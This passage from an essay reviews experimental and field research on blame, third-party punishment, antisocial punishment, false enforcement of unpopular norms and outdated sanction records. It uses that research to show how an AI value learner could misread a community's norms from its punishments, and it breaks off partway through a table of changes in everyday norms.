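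A third experiment complicates the correction. The partner always suffered a burn, but in some versions Jenny's metal did not cause it, because the partner let go in time and then picked up a different piece of hot metal. When Jenny's attempt failed but the partner was burned in this way, participants assigned her less blame and punishment than earlier participants had when the attempt failed and nobody was hurt. Whether she caused the harm now explained 36% of the variation in judgements of punishment and 56% in blame, but only 6% in wrongness.

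Cushman's explanation is that people make moral judgements through two processes. In the first, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the second, they start from an act and consider the state of mind behind it. When people using the first process find that something else caused the harm, they tend to clear the suspect, even one who intended the same harm. Judgements of wrongness depend mainly on the second process.

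Like Jenny before she starts welding, an AI system deciding what to do can estimate which outcomes are likely but can't be certain which will occur. Judgements of wrongness suit that position better than penalties do. A system that learned only from penalties might treat a reckless act as minor, because most people who commit it are lucky and receive light penalties.

The gap between people's judgements of wrongness and the punishments they give probably varies with culture, and Cushman's volunteers had chosen to visit a website about morality. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reviews ethnographic reports of societies in which a victim's family may demand compensation or take revenge whether a killing was deliberate, accidental or in self-defence. The offender's relatives may have to pay or become targets even if they knew nothing of the offence.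 In Nautilus' *How the tension between mercy and blame shaped our legal codes*, Cushman says that legal codes tend to begin by considering only outcomes. Records from such settings would contain much more about who suffered harm than about what anyone thought was wrong.

### Paying to punish a stranger

Giving an opinion about a story costs participants nothing, so economists use the third-party punishment game to test whether people will give up money to punish. One player, called the dictator, receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a recipient, who has no say. A third player learns how the sum was divided and may spend their own money to reduce what the dictator has. The players are anonymous and play once.

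In the version that Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher used in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), the dictator starts with 100 points and the third party with 50, and every point that the third party spends takes three from the dictator. If the dictator gives away *t* points and the third party spends *x*, they finish with

dictator: 100 − *t* − 3*x*

recipient: *t*

third party: 50 − *x*.

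If the dictator gives 10 points and the third party spends 10 on punishment, the dictator ends up with 60 points instead of 90, the third party with 40 instead of 50, and the recipient still has 10. The punishment makes nobody richer, so a third party who cared only about money would never punish. Yet about 60% of Fehr and Fischbacher's third parties punished dictators who gave away less than half, and they spent more when the dictator gave less. This looks like evidence that people hold a norm of fair sharing and will pay to uphold it.

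Čellárová and Stäbler (2024), in *Social Norm Perceptions in Third-Party Punishment*, found the same basic result in a similar online game. They recruited from the participant pool of a Czech university laboratory and used Czech crowns and the same ratio of one to three. Of the 296 third parties analysed, about 60% punished a dictator who gave 0 or 10 crowns out of 100, and about half punished one who gave 40. Roughly 20% punished an equal split. Čellárová and Stäbler say this may count as antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contribute to the common good.

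Children in several countries come to punish selfishness as they get older. In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) studied 603 children aged 4 to 14 in Berlin, Germany; La Plata, Argentina; Phoenix, United States; Pune, India; and two rural communities, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Wichí of Argentina. Another child had already chosen either to take one token and give one to a recipient, or to take two and give none. Each participant had three tokens and could give up one to remove one from that child. In the four cities, children reliably punished the selfish choice more than the generous one by the age of 9 or 10. The Shuar and Wichí estimates were in the same direction, but the samples of 32 and 61 children were too small to be conclusive.

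Before the children decided, House and colleagues showed them a video of a local adult stating a rule. Some heard that it was good to take a token from a selfish child, some that it was good to take one from a generous child, and some that either was fine. In La Plata, Phoenix and Pune, the rule against selfishness made older children focus their punishment more on selfish choices. The rule against generosity did not reliably weaken that focus, even though the children had correctly answered a question about what the adult said. In Berlin and the two rural samples, neither rule reliably affected punishment.

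So the children did not simply punish whatever an adult told them to. House and colleagues suggest that they interpreted the videos in light of their existing beliefs about whom to punish, and that children in Berlin may have been surer of those beliefs. This gives a learner modest support for inferring that people who punish an act think it wrong, since the children's punishments seem to have drawn partly on their own beliefs. It is unclear whether those beliefs were private convictions or knowledge of a local norm that they had picked up earlier.

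### What third parties are trying to achieve

Someone who pays to punish a selfish stranger might be upholding a personal standard, enforcing what other people think is right, or reacting to unusual behaviour. Čellárová and Stäbler tried to distinguish these motives by asking each participant how much a dictator should give, how much the other participants thought a dictator should give, and how much dictators actually gave. The average answers were 29.8, 24.4 and 19.6 crowns.

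When each question was analysed separately, people who gave higher answers punished more. The answers were correlated, so Čellárová and Stäbler also put all three into one statistical model. People with higher personal standards still punished more, and so did people who expected dictators to be more generous. But among people who gave the same answers to those two questions, those who thought others had high standards punished less. They suggest that people may feel less need to step in if they believe society already has high standards, and more need if they think everyone else is too lax.

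This has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to learn a community's norms from its punishments. The most active punishers may be people with unusually strict standards who believe that the community does not share them. On the forum, a handful of members who are dismayed by everyone else's manners might file most of the complaints. Their complaints would be sincere, but they would suggest a stricter norm than most members endorse. (The participants also seem to have misjudged each other, because their average guess about other people's standards was about 5 crowns below the average of the standards they reported themselves.)

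Another explanation is that third parties punish to protect themselves. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, argue that in the small groups in which humans evolved, a person who mistreated someone else was likely to mistreat the onlooker later. Punishing that person early would have helped deter this. On this account, people still react as if a selfish stranger might return, even in a one-off anonymous game.

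In the first study, 120 people played a version of the game with real dollars. They also estimated how much the dictator cared about the recipient and about the third party by predicting the dictator's answers to a series of choices, such as whether to keep $10 or let the other person have $20. A dictator who would give up $10 but not $12 to give someone $20 valued that person's money at about 0.55 of their own. When third parties knew only how the dictator had treated the recipient, they inferred that the dictator would treat them badly too, and these inferences predicted how much they punished. In a second study, some third parties were told directly how the dictator treated them, and their punishment then depended on that information.

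A person might be sincerely outraged by unfairness even if outrage evolved because it protected the person who felt it. But whatever the participants in the second study felt, the punishment they gave depended on how the offender treated them. This is a problem for a learner, because if enforcers behave the same way, a record will contain fewer punishments for offences that don't threaten them, and it will understate how wrong people think those offences are.

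Third parties may also punish to look good. Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, had people decide how much money to entrust to someone who had or had not paid to punish a selfish player. They entrusted more to punishers, who were indeed more trustworthy. When third parties could help the victim instead, which is a clearer sign of good character, punishing was rarer and a weaker signal to observers.

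Later research suggests that people gain more in reputation by compensating a victim than by punishing the offender. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2021) reports this result from 24 studies with 21,296 participants. Even participants who preferred to punish wanted partners who compensated. Dhaliwal and colleagues also note that in other experiments, third parties forced to choose between the two often preferred to compensate the victim. A system that counts only penalties could therefore wrongly classify a community as tolerant if its members respond to wrongs mainly by helping the victims.

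People who punish for the sake of an audience need to know what the audience disapproves of, but they need not disapprove of it themselves. In the extreme case, called false enforcement, they publicly punish breaches of a norm they do not privately support. The Czech players were anonymous, and their punishment followed their own standards more than those they attributed to others. These results are compatible if an audience changes what people punish for. If so, anonymous reports to a moderator should be better evidence of private opinion than public denunciations, although neither experiment tested this directly.

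The game may exaggerate how often people punish for any of these reasons. The third party's only task is to decide whether to spend money punishing a selfish stranger, so participants may punish because they think the experimenter expects it. Eric Pedersen, William McAuliffe and Michael McCullough (2018), in *The Unresponsive Avenger*, ran five experiments that reduced this pressure. Participants either received an insult from a stranger or saw the stranger insult a friend or someone they did not know. They punished people who insulted them and, to a lesser degree, people who insulted their friends. When the victim was a stranger, they felt some anger but hardly ever punished.

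Memories of real conflicts suggest the same thing. Pedersen and colleagues (2020), in *When and Why Do Third Parties Punish Outside of the Lab?*, asked 1,294 people in the United States and Japan about conflicts they had witnessed. Witnesses who did not value the victim's welfare punished the offender in only 1 or 2% of cases. Anger, intervention and punishment all depended on how much the witness cared about the people involved. When a record shows no punishment, the witnesses may therefore have been indifferent to the victim rather than approving of the act.

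### Punishment on a railway platform

The philosopher Francesco Guala had already argued in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012) that, although people punish at their own expense in such laboratory games, this does not prove that such punishment sustains cooperation elsewhere. The anthropological reports he reviewed contained little evidence of individuals making large sacrifices to punish on their own. People in small societies relied more on methods that demanded little of the punisher, such as gossip, ridicule and shunning, or acted together so that no one had to face the offender alone.

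Field experiments partly answer this criticism by showing that some strangers do punish. In *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014) staged breaches of everyday norms in front of people who did not know they were in a study. Some onlookers confronted the offender, and others punished indirectly by withholding help. Onlookers who had a chance to withhold help were less likely to confront. Other strangers did not reward those who confronted the offender, which suggests that the reputational benefits Jordan and colleagues found in the laboratory may be hard to obtain in public places such as station platforms.

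*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (2016), a later study by the same researchers, tested whether worse offences bring more punishment. At two railway stations in Cologne, an actress dropped litter near a passenger who was standing alone. She dropped either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag of rubbish that included the cup. In half of the trials she then appeared to drop some books by accident, so that the passenger could help or refuse to. A colleague a few metres away noted what happened.

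Passengers surveyed at the stations said that littering with the bag was worse than littering with the cup, bothered them more and deserved a sterner reprimand. But of the 404 passengers in the experiment, 14.9% confronted the actress over the cup and 14.4% over the bag, and those who confronted her were no harsher about the bag. In the earlier study, 43% helped with the books when nobody had littered. In this experiment, 13% helped after the cup and 12% after the bag. If punishment had risen with severity as steeply as it does in laboratory games, the experiment would almost certainly have detected the increase.

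Fear seems to explain some of this. Among survey respondents who said the littering would bother them but they would not punish it, 54% of those asked about the cup and 67% of those asked about the bag said they feared retaliation. Withholding help carries no such risk. Most respondents who would refuse to help someone who had dropped the bag would also refuse to help someone who had dropped the cup, and the reason they gave was that the smaller offence was already bad enough.

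The drop in help is good evidence that the passengers had a norm against littering, but their reactions gave almost no evidence of how much worse they thought the bag was. Written codes can grade penalties more finely, partly because a court does not have to worry about an offender's anger. Balafoutas and colleagues think their results help explain why societies create formal institutions. A learner might therefore find out from everyday reactions which acts people disapprove of, but would need formal penalties or direct questions to learn how serious each one is. However, the experiment covered only this minor norm in one German city, and a theft or an assault might have produced a different reaction.

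### Gossip and avoidance

*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) asked 257 Dutch adults to report every day for two weeks on any behaviour they considered immoral, unacceptable or improper. The participants described 1,507 incidents, most in enough detail for the researchers to compare responses. They told someone else about the offender's behaviour in 44% of cases, confronted the offender in 35% and avoided the offender in 35% (a person could do all three). When participants were present and could have spoken up, they confronted the offender about as often as they told someone else.

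When participants thought the behaviour was more wrong, they were more likely to gossip about the offender or avoid them, and less likely to confront them. Molho and colleagues think that people see serious offenders as more likely to retaliate. Participants who had less power than the offender also gossiped more, avoided the offender more and confronted them less. Participants in general were more likely to confront an offender if they valued that person or were themselves the victim.

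If a workplace filed a written complaint only when someone openly confronted a colleague, and its staff behaved like these participants, the file would miss about two thirds of the behaviour they objected to. It would also over-represent complaints by victims and by managers about their juniors, and under-represent the offences people thought worst. A learner that took frequent complaints as a sign of strong disapproval could get the order of seriousness partly backwards. Most real workplaces would leave even less evidence, since people usually confront one another aloud.

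Participants in the diary study reported on themselves, and some may have claimed to have spoken up when they had not. They also decided what counted as an offence, so the study cannot show how often people fail to notice a breach or have stopped caring about it. But its main finding matches the surveys in Cologne, where people were also warier of confrontation when the offence was worse.

In some societies, third parties settle disputes without punishing anyone. In *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice* (2022), Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield studied how the Mentawai, who farm and forage on the Indonesian island of Siberut, respond to wrongs such as theft. Victims and their families demanded payment from the offender, and third parties mediated. A list of these payments would be a useful record of which acts give people a claim against one another.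 But the amounts might depend as much on how hard each family bargained as on how wrong the act was.

Not every society without strong courts works like this. House and colleagues cite research on the Turkana, herders in East Africa, which found that punishment sustains cooperation in their raids on other groups. So a learner cannot assume that outsiders' punishments are missing everywhere official records are thin. It would have to find out how each community handles offenders before interpreting an absence of punishments.

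Gossip is hardest to interpret when a learner compares communities. Eriksson and colleagues found that people consider gossip more appropriate in countries where they consider physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate. People in two countries might disapprove of an act equally, but rebuke the offender in public in the first country and complain to their friends in the second. Spoken complaints leave no record, and typed ones are usually in private messages that a learner should not be able to read. A system trained on public reactions would probably conclude that people in the second country minded the act less.

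## Experiments in which people enforce harmful or disliked rules

Missing punishments can make people seem more tolerant than they are, but frequent punishments can also mislead, because people sometimes enforce rules that leave everyone worse off or that they privately want gone. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) gave a theoretical reason to expect harmful rules to survive by showing that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group.

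Punishing someone usually harms the punisher in some way, so it ought to be rare. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who follow a rule but leave the punishing to others can exploit those who punish. The problem disappears if people also punish anyone who fails to punish. *Tit for Tattling* (2022), a paper on cooperation and communication, describes a strategy of punishing offenders, then those who fail to punish them, and so on indefinitely.

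In a hypothetical village, everyone has to wear a heavy woollen hat in summer. A villager loses 2 units of comfort by wearing the hat, 1 by scolding a bareheaded neighbour, and 10 by being shunned. The villagers shun anyone who goes bareheaded and anyone who fails to scold a bareheaded neighbour. If everyone else behaves this way, each villager does better to wear the hat, losing 2 instead of 10, and to scold, losing 1 instead of 10. Nobody has a reason to stop, although they would all be 2 units better off without the rule. The arrangement holds as long as people lose more by being punished than by obeying or by punishing others. This condition doesn't depend on the rule's benefit to the group, which can be zero or negative.

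Once everyone obeys, there is hardly anyone to scold, so the villagers can keep up the threat with little effort. A long history of consistent enforcement is therefore poor evidence that a rule is useful or popular. But the argument only concerns whether such a rule can last once it exists, not how the villagers came to adopt the hats or how often real groups end up with rules like this.

### Punishing people who contribute

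Economists study cooperation with the public goods game, in which players choose between keeping money and paying it into a project that benefits the whole group. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same version with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Groups of four played for real money. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to all four players. A player who gave *g* tokens in a group that gave *G* altogether finished the round with

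20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*.

Players get back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, so they always earn more by keeping everything, but the group gets back 1.6. If nobody contributes, each player finishes with 20 tokens, and if everybody contributes everything, each finishes with 32. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider finishes with 44 and the others with 24.

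The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also punish each other. After seeing what the others had given, each player could assign up to ten deduction points to any other player. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three, and players did not learn who had punished them.

Herrmann and colleagues counted a punishment as antisocial if the target had given at least as much as the punisher. This includes one free rider punishing another and, more strangely, someone punishing the most generous player in the group. Students in some cities rarely punished antisocially, while students in others punished people who had given as much as they had, or more, just as harshly as people who had given less. Punishment of free riders differed much less from city to city. The table shows the three cities with the least antisocial punishment and the three with the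 most.

| City | Antisocial punishment | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | least | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | second least | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | third least | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | third most | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | second most | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | most | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Across the 16 cities, contributions tended to be lower where there was more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Similar experiments in the United States and western Europe had always found an increase, so a researcher who knew only those would have thought that punishment reliably supports cooperation.

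Revenge is a likely motive in most of the cities. Students who lost points to punishment in one round tended to punish more antisocially in the next. They could not identify their punishers, but they had reason to suspect the generous players. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives as well. Competitive players may have wanted to get ahead of everyone else, and some players may have resented generous ones for making them look bad. Others may have wanted a fairly generous player to give even more, or may have believed that everybody should behave alike.

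A value learner can have an accurate record of punishments and still infer the wrong norm from it. A complete list of the punishments in Muscat would include many punishments of generous players, and a learner might infer a norm against generosity when the punishers were only taking revenge. (If the punishers believed that everybody should give the same amount, they were enforcing a norm, but it was a norm of conformity.) On the forum for home cooks, a member whose comment the moderators have just removed might start reporting the most helpful contributors because he suspects them of having complained about him. A learner that knew the order of events could give less weight to reports from people who had recently been punished themselves.

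Herrmann and colleagues also looked for features of a society that correlated with antisocial punishment. Surveys had asked residents of each country whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are ever justified. Where people condemned these more strongly, students punished free riders more and generous players less. Antisocial punishment was also lower where the rule of law was stronger, as measured by an index of confidence in the police, the courts and contracts. Informal punishments may therefore be a poorer guide to cooperative norms where official records are also less trustworthy. But one group of students per city is limited evidence for comparing countries, and countries with a weak rule of law differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

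### Enforcing a harmful norm

In that game, contributions helped the group. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the payoffs so that contributions harmed the group. They had 232 students at Monash University in Melbourne play in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 30 units and could contribute up to 20. In the harmful version, each unit contributed paid 0.2 units to each of the four players, so the group got back 0.8 units for every unit it put in. If everyone gave 20 units, each finished with 26 instead of 30. Contributing still looked generous, because a player who gave 20 units alone lost 16 while the other three gained 4 each. In a neutral version, each unit contributed paid 0.25 units to each player, so the group got back exactly what it put in.

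Half of the groups could punish, at the same ratio of one to three. In the harmful game, players gave an average of 3.4 units a round with punishment and 0.7 without it. In the neutral game, they gave 5.6 with punishment and 1.6 without it. Players who gave less than the others in their group received over three times as many penalty points as those who gave more. Players mostly said afterwards that they had punished for reasons of fairness or to raise contributions. Revenge was difficult because the computer reassigned the players' identifiers in every round.

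In the harmful game, the students punished one another into contributions that made the group slightly poorer. These extra contributions cost each player 10.8 units over the whole session, not counting losses from punishment itself. That is less than 2% of the 600 units each player received, because most contributions stayed far below the maximum.

Abbink and colleagues tested whether the punishers were enforcing a shared norm or only their own preferences. They had 115 people read the instructions for the harmful game and rate how socially appropriate each possible contribution was. Raters could earn an extra $10 if their answer matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say. More than half rated a contribution of zero as very inappropriate, even though it was the best choice for the group. Half rated every contribution above nine units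 as at least somewhat appropriate. Raters disapproved of giving nothing whether or not the game allowed punishment, which suggests that the students already held the norm before the experiment and used punishment to enforce it.

Punishment may have strengthened the norm in turn. Some raters also saw what happened in the first 19 rounds of a real game. Among the 30 who saw a game with punishment, those who saw more punishment condemned a contribution of zero more strongly (rank correlation of about 0.67). Radkani and colleagues similarly found that people infer wrongness from punishment. But these raters were predicting a common opinion, so they may have concluded only that other people minded.

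For the same reason, the ratings do not establish that the students endorsed the norm, though they are good evidence that it existed and that people enforced it. The inference clearly fails at the last step, where the learner adopts the norm, because an AI system that copied these students would make everyone in its group poorer.

Abbink and colleagues think people may have been following a familiar rule of fairness or generosity without checking its consequences. They compare this to exchanging Christmas presents, which is both generous and inefficient. A learner that understood why people normally want contributions could notice that the reason did not apply here. But it would need more than a list of punishments to find this out, because the list fits both a rule that nobody should benefit at another's expense and a rule that people with money should share it. Abbink and colleagues could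 not tell which rule the players had in mind, even after reading the players' explanations.

### Punishing a dissenter one agrees with

Players in both of these games punished anonymously, so they had little reason to punish for show. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) studied people who had an audience. They suspected that people who give in to social pressure worry that others will notice their insincerity. Criticising a dissenter is one way to look sincere. If so, people might publicly enforce an opinion they do not hold, even when nobody has told them to.

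Willer and colleagues recruited 52 undergraduates for what they described as a study of taste, and lost one participant's data in a computer crash. To make the students nervous about looking unsophisticated, the researchers told them all that they had qualified for a "high art appreciation group" and would later discuss the wines face to face. Participants sat at separate computers in groups of six. Each believed they were communicating with the other five, but a program supplied the others' answers.

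Each participant tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle. Cups A and B were identical, and the researchers had added vinegar to cup C. Before grading the wines, participants saw four other tasters praise wine A and grade wine B very low, mostly below the wine with vinegar. After the participant had answered, a sixth taster broke with the consensus and gave A and B the same top grade. Everyone then graded the other tasters' abilities. Half of the participants did this anonymously, and the other half did it in public and had to go first.

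Of the 51 participants, 27 went along with the group by grading wine B below wine A. These conformers rated the dissenter lower than the people who had agreed with the consensus when they graded the other tasters in public, but preferred the dissenter when they graded anonymously. Participants who had not conformed preferred the dissenter in both conditions. A learner with only the public grades would have inferred that most of these tasters sincerely looked down on the dissenter.

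To judge what participants really thought of the wines, Willer and colleagues relied on the anonymous grades and on a separate test in which 17 people, tasting without social pressure, rated A and B about equally. They did not ask participants directly, because people who have just stated their beliefs to a researcher feel pressure to act consistently with them. Some of the 27 may honestly have preferred wine A, since 11 other participants rated B higher than A even though the wines were identical. But an honest preference would not explain why the conformers' opinion of the dissenter depended on who could see it. Alternatively, the anonymous graders may have disagreed with the dissenter about the wine but admired the courage to speak up. Even then, they did not believe that others should follow the consensus, and the public criticism was insincere.

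In a pilot version with 18 participants, however, participants refused to go along when the other tasters praised the wine that contained vinegar. Willer and colleagues think people may need to be somewhat unsure of their own judgement before they will enforce someone else's, at least when the pressure is this mild.

A second study replaced the wine with an academic text that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. Willer and colleagues presented it to 76 students as the work of a Harvard professor. Students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where a D is 1 and an A is 4. Those who graded it publicly, after four others had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73. When they rated the others publicly, the students who had praised the text favoured their fellow admirers over a lone critic. When they did so anonymously, they rated the critic and the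 admirers about the same, a smaller shift than in the wine tasting.

False enforcement works only if onlookers believe it, and a third study tested whether they do. In it, 45 students read the same text and then heard about a person, A, who had praised it in a group discussion. Half learned that A had rated the competence of a fellow admirer at 8 out of 10 and that of a critic at 3. The rest learned that A had given both a 5. The students then guessed how A had rated the text earlier in an anonymous questionnaire. Their average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if A had marked down the critic and 6.31 if not. The students' own opinions of the text did not affect their guesses, so those who thought it was nonsense did not suspect A of pretending.

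These experiments undermine the inference that people endorse the norms they enforce. Observers took public enforcement as a sign of conviction even when conformers had an obvious motive to pretend, and an AI that learned from human observers would copy this error.

### How a few believers can recruit everyone else

Before these experiments, *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) used a computer simulation to find out how far false enforcement could spread. Its 1,000 simulated people, called agents, were arranged on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Five were true believers who always obeyed the norm. The other 995 privately opposed it, and the strength of their convictions, *S*, was spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. At the start, everyone acted on their private beliefs and nobody enforced anything.

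Each opponent then responded to the pressure from its neighbours. Let *E* be the share of neighbours enforcing the norm, minus the share enforcing the opposite. In the simulation, an opponent

obeys the norm if *E* > *S*

enforces the norm if *E* > *S* + 0.125.

The extra 0.125 represents the burden of enforcement. An opponent with three true believers among its eight neighbours, and nobody pushing the other way, faces a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375. That is enough to make nearly any opponent obey, and to make the roughly two thirds with convictions weaker than 0.25 enforce the norm as well. Their enforcement adds to the pressure on the next neighbours along, who begin to enforce the norm too.

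When the five believers lived close together, they set off a cascade that led to nearly universal enforcement. The norm did not spread when Centola and colleagues scattered the believers at random or let every agent observe the whole population, because the believers were then too few to put enough pressure on anyone. Adding an equal number of equally stubborn opponents did not stop the cascades.

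Under some conditions in the simulation, five true believers could set off a cascade of enforcement when 500 could not. True believers in the model enforce the norm only when they see too many neighbours breaking it, so those surrounded by other believers rarely enforce it. False enforcers, who oppose the norm but enforce it under pressure, continue even when everyone around them obeys. After a cascade, they would keep the norm going even if the true believers stopped enforcing it.

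A record of that population would show almost everyone enforcing a norm that 99.5% of them opposed. The norm would also be hard to dislodge. Under pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately reject a norm but think most others accept it, one open dissenter may be enough to reveal the truth, but here the dissenter would actually be punished. Centola and colleagues chose the rules their agents follow, so the simulation shows that such a population is possible but doesn't show that any real one resembles it. The wine and text experiments tested whether individuals behave as Centola and colleagues assumed, but not whether a cascade follows.

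### When onlookers suspect the enforcer

Enforcing a rule does not always convince others that the enforcer is sincere. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point to China's Cultural Revolution, when people who accused others of disloyalty to Mao often came under suspicion of trying to protect themselves. They noticed that the researchers in the earlier experiments had asked everyone to judge the others. Someone who has to give an opinion and declines to criticise a dissenter seems to side with the dissenter. But in ordinary life a person can usually say nothing and pretend not to have noticed, so speaking up unprompted might look suspicious, especially if the speaker has reason to fear an accusation.

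Kim and Zuckerman Sivan tested this with two sets of stories, which 509 and 574 American adults read online. In the stories, six new college students discuss whether their college should ban alcohol. Five publicly oppose a ban, and an accident reveals that the sixth supports it. The organiser then announces that two students had supported a ban in an anonymous questionnaire, so one of the five must be hiding their opinion. In one set of stories, the known dissenter adds that he is quite sure who it is. Readers rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was that a particular student had secretly supported the ban. The table gives the average ratings by what that student did next.

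| What the student did | Dissenter hints that he can name the other supporter | No hint |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised the dissenter when the organiser asked for an opinion | 4.62 | 4.23 |
| Called all opinions equally valid when the organiser asked | 6.74 | 6.32 |
| Criticised the dissenter unprompted | 6.02 | 4.49 |
| Kept silent when nobody had asked | 4.77 | 5.47 |

When the organiser asked for an opinion, readers trusted a student who criticised the dissenter more than one who declined to, as in the study by Willer and colleagues. But when an accusation seemed likely, readers were more suspicious of a student who criticised the dissenter unprompted than of one who kept silent. When nothing hinted at an accusation, they did not hold unprompted criticism against the student.

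Kim and Zuckerman Sivan infer that people may often leave norms unenforced to avoid drawing suspicion to themselves. That would limit false enforcement, but it would also remove some sincere punishments from the record. Their experiments do not test this, because participants judged characters in a story and never had to decide whether to speak up. The ratings also cannot show that readers are good at detecting pretence, because the student's real opinion is not part of the story.

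### Looking for false enforcement in a record

The design of the wine tasting suggests a comparison that a learner could make with real data. Many forums let members rebuke each other in public and report comments anonymously. Suppose members of the cooking forum publicly scold anyone who admits to using stock cubes but almost never report such comments, while they both scold and report insults. They would then seem more sincere about the rule against insults than about the rule against stock cubes. Comparing the ratio of public to anonymous sanctions across several rules would be more informative than comparing total numbers, because people have less reputation to gain from anonymous reports and may make fewer of them even when they are sincere. The comparison would also depend on members trusting that their reports were anonymous.

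The log should also record whether anyone asked the punisher to act. A moderator on duty has to respond to a complaint in some way, while a member who joins in unprompted chooses to. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan's results suggest that people interpret these two responses differently when accusations are circulating. A learner could also check whether enforcement declines as obedience spreads. The simulation implies that sincere enforcers ease off when everyone around them complies and false enforcers continue, but none of these studies tested this on people.

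Anonymity removes the motive to impress an audience, but not other motives. The students in Muscat and Athens punished generous players anonymously, and the students in Melbourne enforced a harmful norm anonymously. If people punish violations of a rule even when they are anonymous, a learner has better grounds for thinking that they sincerely support the rule, but it still has to consider whether they are taking revenge and whether the rule does any good.

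There is little evidence about how much false enforcement to expect. The three main studies by Willer and colleagues had 172 participants in total, all students, and the crucial comparison in the wine tasting split only 27 conformers into two groups. The participants were strangers, the norms concerned wine and prose rather than morality, and the punishment was a bad grade that participants lost nothing by giving. Willer and colleagues expect false enforcement to be rarer when punishers have much to lose by punishing, and more common in religious, military and professional groups whose members depend on one another's approval. A learner therefore could not apply the wine tasting's rate of insincerity to a moderation log. It would have to compare public and anonymous sanctions separately in each community, and many communities keep no record of the anonymous ones.

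## Norm change and out-of-date records

Sanctions can mislead a learner even when the punishers were sincere, because a group's punishments and its members' views can change at different speeds.

### Why sanctions and attitudes fall out of step

People can change their minds without telling anyone, but a written rule stays in force until someone with the authority repeals it. Suppose the forum for home cooks bans microwave recipes. Members may gradually stop objecting to these recipes while moderators keep deleting them because the rule requires it. Members who notice the deletions may then think that others still object, and so keep their own opinions to themselves. Sanctions can also change before opinions do, for instance if a new owner bans recipes that nobody minded.

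The number of sanctions also depends on how much people disagree. Suppose that a share *s* of members support the ban. Supporters post only oven recipes and rebuke anyone who posts a microwave recipe, while opponents post only microwave recipes and rebuke nobody. If one randomly chosen member reads each recipe, the share of recipes that draw a rebuke is

*s* × (1 − *s*).

With 50% support, 25 recipes in every 100 draw a rebuke. With 90% support only 9 do, because few people break the rule, and with 10% support only 9 do, because few people enforce it. A burst of rebukes may therefore mean that members are arguing about a norm, and a later fall may mean that either side has won. The learner could tell which side won by counting microwave recipes, which would make up 10% of the total if the rule's supporters won and 90% if its opponents did. In real groups, some supporters break the rule and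 some opponents enforce it for show, so rebukes need not peak at exactly 50% support.

### A ten-year file for a dead rule

Suppose a forum banned microwave recipes, and its moderators deleted 100 of them a year for eight years. The owner then dropped the rule, and the moderators deleted none for the next two years. A learner that pooled all ten years would count 800 deletions, an average of 80 a year, and would wrongly conclude that the forum still strictly enforced the rule.

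The learner could give recent years more weight. If moderators made *n*ₖ deletions *k* years ago, counting the latest year as zero, the weighted average is

Σ *w*ₖ*n*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ, where *w*ₖ = (1/2)^(*k*/*h*).

The half-life *h* is the number of years a record takes to lose half its weight. With a half-life of one year, the last two years carry three quarters of the total weight, and the average falls from 80 to 25.

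But the learner then relies on less data, which matters most for rules that people seldom break. Suppose the forum also bans members from selling home-made jam, and this rule has led to an average of one deletion a year throughout, with the number varying by chance. The table compares four ways of weighting the file. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate for the jam rule, a measure of its typical error.

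| Weighting | Estimate for the dead microwave rule | Typical error for the live jam rule |
|---|---|---|
| All ten years equally | 80 a year | 0.32 |
| Half-life of two years | 48 a year | 0.43 |
| Half-life of one year | 25 a year | 0.58 |
| Last two years only | 0 a year | 0.71 |

A learner that used only the last two years of records would be right about microwave recipes. But there is a 14% chance that those two years contain no deletions for selling jam, in which case the learner would wrongly conclude that the rule against it had lapsed. It would make the same mistake about roughly one in seven similar rules.

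The learner can decide separately for each rule how many years of records to use. A drop from 100 deletions to none is very unlikely to be chance, so the learner could discard the first eight years for microwave recipes and keep all ten for jam.

### How fast norms change

Old records deserve more weight if norms change slowly, and everyday norms seem to. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys from 2000–2003 and 2023–2024. People in 22 societies had used a six-point scale to rate how appropriate 12 behaviours were in 10 situations, such as at a funeral, on a bus or in a job interview. The table gives some of the changes.

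| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Share of societies where ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Swearing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
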